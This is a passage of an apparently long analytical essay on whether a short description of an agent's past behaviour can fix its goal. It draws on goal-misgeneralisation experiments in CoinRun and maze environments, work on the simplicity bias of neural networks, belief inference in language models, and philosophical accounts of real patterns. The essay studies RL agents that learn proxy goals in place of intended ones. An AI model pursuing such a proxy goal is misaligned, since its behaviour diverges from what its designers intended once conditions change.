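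- Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also makes random changes to the stored levels.

Under domain randomisation, the agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, the regret-based methods all produced the intended behaviour at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret calculations produced it in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was a distinguishing one. But exact regret is rarely available, and when ACCEL estimated it from the agent's best past scores, it did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests.

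The regret-based methods also failed when they encountered too few distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a variant where they could, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

An observer needs far fewer distinguishing levels to identify the learned goal than the learner needs to learn the intended one. Suppose domain randomisation puts the cheese away from the corner in 1% of a mouse's training mazes, and the mouse still learns to go to the corner. Over 1,000 training mazes, the observer will see the mouse pass up the cheese about ten times. At the corridor's error rate, ten such choices outweigh a 40-bit advantage for "reach the cheese". The observer can then identify the mouse's goal from the training record, even though mazes of this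 kind didn't teach the mouse to seek the cheese.

This also suggests that such learners are not ideal compressors of their reward data. Correcting the errors of a rule that fails in 1% of cases takes more bits as the data grows, so an ideal compressor would eventually switch to a longer rule that always works. Yet much longer training made domain randomisation only slightly more robust in the dish maze.

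### Do networks favour short descriptions?

There is good evidence that common neural networks favour simple functions in at least one sense. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, later published in *Nature Communications*), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 such functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by applying a Lempel-Ziv compression measure to the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

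Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with a strong simplicity bias did much better when the true function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, the networks made many more errors on simple functions. Networks with either a strong or weak bias did badly on very complex functions.

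This experiment is strong evidence that the bias helps networks generalise, but the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. A closer match to the corridor would be to train the networks only on inputs that begin with 0 and test them on inputs that begin with 1.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more broadly that large networks, especially transformers, tend to favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real-world data have the same tendency. It supports this with upper bounds on a model's expected error, which add to its training error a term that depends on how compressible the model is. These bounds apply to new examples from the training distribution, so they don't cover tests where the coin has moved.

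A theorem by Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, comes closer, because it concerns what a network computes on every possible input. Engineers often penalise large weights during training. Musat considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. As functions become more complex, the smallest total weight size that can compute a function f approaches

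K(f) / log₂ K(f),

in units of the smallest allowed weight, where the total may add up the weights' sizes or a fixed power of them. A network with the smallest weights that fit its training data would then be close to the shortest program that fits them.

The approximation is too coarse for the corridor. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,200 units, and three more bits add only 0.14 units. The result also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Musat's preliminary work suggests that, under the usual priors, a mixture over all the weights that fit the data would probably not match Solomonoff's mixture.

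Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory helps explain Mingard and colleagues' findings. He finds the bias they identified interesting, but he thinks it isn't very useful, or even meaningful, to treat it as a stand-in for "the" universal preference for simplicity, because any predictor favours what is short in some code.

The bias also varies with the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links it to ReLU, a standard component that sets negative values to zero. In some tasks, networks did better with components fitted to the dataset instead of ReLU, because they learned more complex functions.

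Researchers don't agree on one measure of simplicity either. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) contrasts description length with the learning coefficient, which measures how many parameters a model effectively uses. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) argues that simplicity, as defined by a complexity measure chosen in advance, is a reliable guide to generalisation beyond the training domain. An observer of a trained agent would still need to know which measure its training followed.

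### Using the learner's bias as the code

A defender of the shortest hypothesis can reply that a good observer would measure length in a code where a goal is short if the agent's learning method acquires it easily, rather than in English or an arbitrary programming language. The agreement between the observer's bias and the learning method's bias would then follow from the choice of code.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested an idea of this kind in image classification. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. A digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. Every image also had a watermark, which was a good clue only to a network that had learned many arbitrary patterns.

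To measure the code length of a rule such as "use the colour", the researchers trained fresh networks on images in which all the other clues were shuffled. They then added up the extra prediction losses from before the networks had mastered the rule. A rule is short by this measure if the networks learn it from a few examples.

Under the two-part code, a longer rule overtakes a shorter one after N examples, where

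N = (difference in rule length) / (bits saved per example).

If using the shape took 3,000 bits more than using the colour and saved half a bit per image, the networks should switch from colour to shape at about 6,000 images. Marty and colleagues varied the reliability and complexity of the clues and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of trained networks. The predictions also matched how the networks performed on test sets in which only one clue still worked. More data didn't always help, since large datasets led the networks to switch from the shape to watermarks that might be useless elsewhere.

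This is the best evidence here that code lengths can predict out-of-distribution behaviour when the code comes from the learner. But Marty and colleagues knew the candidate clues beforehand and treated them as separate, whereas real networks mixed them and switched between them gradually. In the corridor, "reach the coin" also saves no bits per move while the coin is on the right, so the formula gives no switching point and the prediction would depend entirely on the difference in rule length.

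To apply the method to CoinRun, researchers could train some new agents to reach randomly placed coins and others to reach the end of levels without coins. The goal that the agents learned faster would be the shorter one. If that was "go right", the researchers could predict how the original agent would respond to a displaced coin without testing it on one. This prediction would have a better basis than the lengths we assumed, but it would depend on training other agents outside the original distribution. Avoiding a test of the original agent in this way is not enough to support the redundancy claim.

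The reply would need successful predictions in reinforcement learning as well as in classification. Researchers would have to measure the description lengths and publish their predictions before testing many agents, including some in games like Keys and Chests, where learning speed and brevity in English may favour different goals. They would also have to say which component the code describes, since CoinRun's critic generalised differently from the component that chose the moves. An agent's earlier training matters too. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes some complex rules easier to learn, so a code measured on networks trained from scratch might not fit a pretrained one.

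### Predicting language models from inferred beliefs

Few observers can retrain a large language model to measure its bias, so they usually have to work from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* says the standard assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for such agents. But observers can still ask whether attributing a mental state to a model helps them predict what it does next.

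Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked this question about beliefs rather than goals. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number, the model's degree of belief.

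They inferred this number from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of comparable pairs of answers in the right order, where chance would give 50%. More flexible versions with two numbers or more complicated curves didn't predict detectably better.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the method on new kinds of decision. A prompt could instruct the model to act if the probability was above one third, describe a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gained two points or lost one. An agent that maximises its expected score would act above the same probability in all three framings. They fitted the method to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with three subject areas. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate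 even when both the framing and the subject were new.

These experiments infer beliefs rather than goals. The prompts described the decision and often its payoffs, so there was much less to infer about what the model was trying to achieve. The decisions were also single choices, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work. The beliefs were not fixed properties of a model either. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, the particular line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave.

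A similar test for goals would infer a model's goal from its choices in some tasks, then predict its choices in new tasks where a rival goal would lead to different ones. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that such a test could be worth running even when a simple hypothesis fits well. Predictions for the less capable models were markedly less accurate in new framings and subjects than in familiar ones, although the hypothesis that a model has a single degree of belief was just as simple for these models as for the more capable ones.

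## Is predicting unseen cases part of what makes an attributed goal real?

In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, inferred beliefs predicted a language model's decisions in new framings and subjects, which might suggest that the model really has those beliefs. If an attributed belief or goal must predict behaviour in unseen cases to be real, then a short description of behaviour already observed can't by itself establish that an agent has one. Philosophers have discussed this mainly as a question about patterns.

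Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The *physical stance* predicts from the laws of physics instead, and the *design stance* from what a thing's parts are for. The intentional stance makes it easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, whereas nobody could work this out by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture is a formal version of the intentional stance.

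In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether the beliefs and desires behind such predictions are real. He defines a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones and random noise has flipped some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are flipped, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the rule plus its exceptions is a shorter description if the rule takes fewer than 170 bits to state.

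Both goals in the corridor are real patterns by this definition, because each describes the 200 moves much more briefly than a full list does. But the two goals predict opposite moves when the coin is on the left, so a pattern can be real in this sense and still predict the wrong move in that case.

Yet Dennett also appeals to prediction. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones says he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett also remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, therefore reads him as proposing two criteria, economical description and better-than-chance prediction.

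### Two interpretations of Ella

In Dennett's most important example for goal attribution, Brown and Jones each give a detailed account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't.

Dennett thinks that if Ella kills herself, as Brown predicted, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better than Jones did. Both men expect some of their predictions to fail and attribute the failures to noise. Jones can treat the suicide as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Over the years each may win some of their disagreements, and the sequence of wins may contain nothing that either could use to improve his account. Dennett concludes that there could then be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs.

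Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones would sometimes bet on different outcomes.

A failed prediction still counts as evidence in this story. If Brown and Jones each expect to be right 95% of the time, every disagreement moves the balance of evidence by about 4.25 bits towards whichever of them predicted correctly. An account can also fail altogether. Dennett's example is a defender who has to claim that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, because of some further fantasy, and so on. In MDL terms, each such excuse makes the hypothesis longer.

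Suppose the two men are equally accurate over 1,000 predictions, each with two possible outcomes. They agree on 900 and are right on 95% of those. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right on 50. Each man is then wrong 95 times, and encoding what Ella did takes about 453 bits under either account. A third account could combine the two, giving each outcome a probability of one half whenever they disagree, and would need only 358 bits. If the combination takes fewer than 95 extra bits to state, MDL selects it, and it gives the suicide a probability of one half. If it takes more, MDL selects whichever original account has the shorter total. That account makes a definite prediction about the suicide, but each account was right in only half of the past disagreements.

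The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, mentions a result from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of pattern and prediction. The theory includes a proof that the simplest of the best possible predictors is unique, apart from cases with probability zero. This doesn't remove the indeterminacy between Brown and Jones, because both fall short of the best possible predictions. If the coin in the corridor is always on the right, the result also leaves open what to predict for a coin on the left, because that case has probability zero.

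In the corridor, unlike in Ella's case, an observer who moved the coin a few times would soon see a pattern in which goal predicted the behavior correctly. "Go right" and "reach the coin" give different predictions only when the coin is on the left, and if either goal is correct, its predictions will be right in about 95% of those cases.

### Why Ladyman and Ross ask for projectability

James Ladyman and Don Ross gave a stricter definition in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, quote it in full and explain its terms. Slightly simplified, it requires two things of a real pattern:

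1. The pattern is projectable.
2. It encodes some data more economically than the full list does, and no simpler real pattern would be enough to calculate the same data.

Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program for the data takes to run.

"Projectable" is Goodman's word for predicates that carry over from observed cases to new ones, such as "green" but not "grue". For Ladyman and Ross, one thing projects another if one can calculate the second from the first, as astronomers calculate a planet's later position from present positions and velocities. A projectable pattern must allow such calculations for several unobserved inputs. This requirement excludes a computer whose only rule is to give one particular output for one particular input.

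Each condition excludes something the other allows. A compressed table of an agent's past moves may be economical without covering any new cases. "Go right, and Paris is in France" covers as many new cases as "go right", but the simpler pattern makes it superfluous. McAllister adds that Ladyman and Ross wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seemed to allow, a proliferation of real patterns and a standard of reality that depends on how much noise the observer will tolerate.

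The definition doesn't specify which unobserved inputs a pattern must cover. The 201st move with the coin on the right is an unobserved case, and both goals predict it well. If such cases are enough, both goals are projectable. But if the pattern must also cover inputs with the coin on the left, at most one goal is projectable, and we can't tell which from the record.

In the more recent *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman says that there are no real things without projectability, and that a real pattern is indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. But he also says that such generalisations hold only in certain domains and at certain scales. A real pendulum follows the textbook description only approximately, for a limited time, and if nothing disturbs it too much. By this standard, "go right" could be a real pattern in corridors with the coin on the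 right, even if it fails in every other corridor.

He accepts less exact descriptions than Dennett does, such as the ideal gas laws, which use three variables to describe a system with about 10²³ degrees of freedom and recover its behaviour only approximately. But he is stricter about whether a description is right about what would happen in other circumstances. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, made successful predictions and also implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. To meet this standard, a goal attribution would have to be right about what the agent would have done if the coin had been on the left.

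Ladyman also requires *triangulation*, meaning that independent kinds of evidence point to the same thing. The last sceptics about atoms accepted that they exist when different methods produced the same value for Avogadro's number. In CoinRun, the goal "go to the wall" would have failed this test because it fitted the critic's estimates but not the agents' moves. An observer can therefore test an attributed goal with evidence from inside the agent as well as with new situations.

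### An account based on compression alone

Suñé and Martínez object that the phrase "several unobserved inputs" doesn't exclude the trivial computer. All the inputs can be joined into one input and all the outputs into one output, and a single rule will again connect the two. They therefore replace projectability with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. On their definition, x projects y if K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that turns x into y, is zero up to a constant.

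They then argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition, restated in these terms, counts superfluous patterns as real. For example, joining three random strings of 200 megabytes each and writing the result twice makes a dataset of 1,200 megabytes. The shortest program for the dataset takes about 600 megabytes. The first string, A₁, is a real pattern in the data, because someone who has it needs only about 400 megabytes more to reconstruct the dataset. Appending 200 megabytes of random noise to A₁ gives a string that is just as useful for reconstructing the data and still shorter than 600 megabytes, so the restated definition counts the whole string, including the noise, as a real pattern.

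Suñé and Martínez's solution is to call a pattern Q dispensable for a dataset D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In words, P is simpler than Q, and anyone who has P gains nothing from Q. The noisy string is dispensable because of A₁. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and isn't dispensable for that dataset.

The corridor shows what happens to prediction under this definition. Let D be the 200 recorded moves, and compare only the two goals. On the plain machine "go right" is three bits shorter, and "reach the coin" adds nothing to it, so "reach the coin" is dispensable. (On the detector machine it is the other way round. The equation also holds only up to a constant, which could easily be more than three bits.)

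If the data also include 20 moves with the coin on the left, 19 of them towards it, "reach the coin" encodes these moves in about 76 fewer bits than "go right", so it is no longer dispensable. "Go right" isn't dispensable either, because the definition never discards a pattern in favour of a longer one. In any case, a pattern needs only one dataset to be real, and "go right" already qualified on the first 200 moves. New data can therefore add real patterns but never remove them. This means the definition no longer requires projectability, at least if that means that a pattern must hold up in new cases.

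This may be acceptable for what Suñé and Martínez want to explain. CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which two of the four bases often occur next to each other, are real patterns although they describe only part of a genome. "Go right" could also be a real but partial pattern. Suñé and Martínez also require the dataset to come from actual empirical research, since otherwise writing down any random string twice would make it real. They leave open what counts as a genuine dataset. If it had to include a wide range of conditions, that requirement would bring projectability back.

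### Do high-level models compress the data?

Dennett assumes in his argument that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of the detailed facts. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A configuration of about 10¹³ cells could work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. Someone who knew this could predict its next state by looking for a good chess move, without calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

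Millhouse (2022), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, argues that data scientists' practice complicates this reading of high-level models and undermines the traditional justification for real patterns. Two face-recognition methods that he cites illustrate how the description that compresses best can fail to be the most useful. "Eigenfaces" describes photographs by the few components that best reproduce their pixels, and much of what these capture is lighting. "Fisherfaces" chooses components that best separate one person from another, even if they reproduce the pixels less well. Similarly, the best short description of a video of the corridor might use most of its bits to describe the walls and the light, and contain little information about what the agent wants.

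MDL goal attribution avoids part of this problem because it encodes only the agent's moves and takes the situations as given. But the observer still has to decide what counts as a move or a coin.

According to Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, Millhouse thinks compressibility isn't enough for judging a pattern because it ignores the interpretation. To find chess in the Game of Life, an observer needs a scheme that maps groups of cells to chess moves. If the scheme's complexity didn't count, one could find chess anywhere. A long enough table could pair each successive state of a stone with a move from a famous game. The chess model would be simple, but the table would contain the whole game and give no move for the stone's next state.

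A sensible response is to add the length of the interpretation to the total. This rules out the stone. It also affects the commitment claim, because "reach the coin" predicts a move in a new corridor only if the observer's rule for recognising coins works there. If the coin there is silver and the rule looks for yellow cells, the hypothesis gives no useful prediction until the observer extends the interpretation.

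### If every pattern is real

McAllister concludes, more radically, that neither economy nor projectability can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any pattern fits any data if one allows enough noise, so a failed prediction only changes the estimate of how noisy the pattern is. After the 20 moves with the coin on the left, "go right" has been wrong 29 times out of 220, so its noise level has risen from 5% to about 13%. McAllister thinks any noise level chosen to divide real patterns from unreal ones would be arbitrary.

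He makes a similar argument about economy. A cause can keep producing the same pattern while other causes add different noise, and some other pattern will compress the data better if there is enough of the right noise. He concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of some structure in the world, since all the data come from it.

An average noise level hides too much when the aim is to predict an agent. The errors of "go right" are concentrated in the moves with the coin on the left, where it was wrong 19 times out of 20. Someone who kept predicting "go right" on those moves, assuming a 13% error rate, would lose about 2.8 bits per move, compared with one bit for someone who gave it even odds. That is worse than chance, which is not an arbitrary threshold. McAllister could answer that the observer chooses to look at these moves separately. That is true, but anyone who has to predict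 the agent when the coin is on the left has good reason to do so.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness describes only the fit between a system and the model someone uses to study it. They mainly criticise a definition under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that may or may not want cheese.

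If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so trying to get cheese looks the same as wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, cheese to eat now, or something to relieve its hunger. We can always add more detail to the goal, and there seems to be no general rule for when to stop. The problem gets harder when there are other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

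Looking inside the agent may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in many ways, though they accept that the classifiers' biases may explain the result. The failure of a few classifiers on raw weights is also weak evidence that the goal left no trace. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse that learned to find cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow.

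On one view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. The best reply is that observers may choose their interpretations, but that choice doesn't determine whether the predictions succeed. If two people write down what "wants any cheese" and "wants this piece" predict a mouse will do when someone swaps the pieces, which prediction matches the mouse's behaviour is a matter of fact. MDL also gives a reason to leave out details that no recorded behaviour depends on. For example, a cheese goal doesn't help compress a record of behaviour in a maze without cheese, so that record doesn't support it.

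This reply doesn't show that there is one true goal. Observers with different languages may still make different attributions, and no behaviour can distinguish "reach the coin" from its double negation. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools, as long as researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

### What this means for the redundancy claim

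The redundancy claim fails most clearly on Ladyman and Ross's definition, which makes projectability a separate condition. If the range of cases includes a coin on the left, no calculation from the 200 moves can show that a goal meets that condition. An observer who says that the agent really wants the coin is claiming that this goal does meet it, even if, as a defender could say, projectability is a condition for a goal to be real and not a rule for choosing between goals.

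The claim is easier to defend if a pattern only has to compress the data at hand. On Dennett's definition, "go right" is a real pattern in the 200 moves, whatever a later test shows. But "reach the coin" is also a real pattern in them, so being real doesn't settle which goal to attribute, and Dennett's bettors would need moves with the coin on the left to find out whose bets win. On Suñé and Martínez's definition, with the plain machine, "reach the coin" is dispensable until the test supplies the data that require it.

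In a case like Ella's, further tests might never settle the matter. This doesn't support the redundancy claim, because an observer can only learn that the disagreements have no pattern by watching how they turn out.

If McAllister is right, the observer can't learn which goal is real from compression or testing, and the claim is only trivially true of reality. But the observer still has to predict the agent, and the two goals imply different moves. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that there is an objective goal to find, likewise recommend observing how AI systems behave over time in realistic simulations under different constraints.
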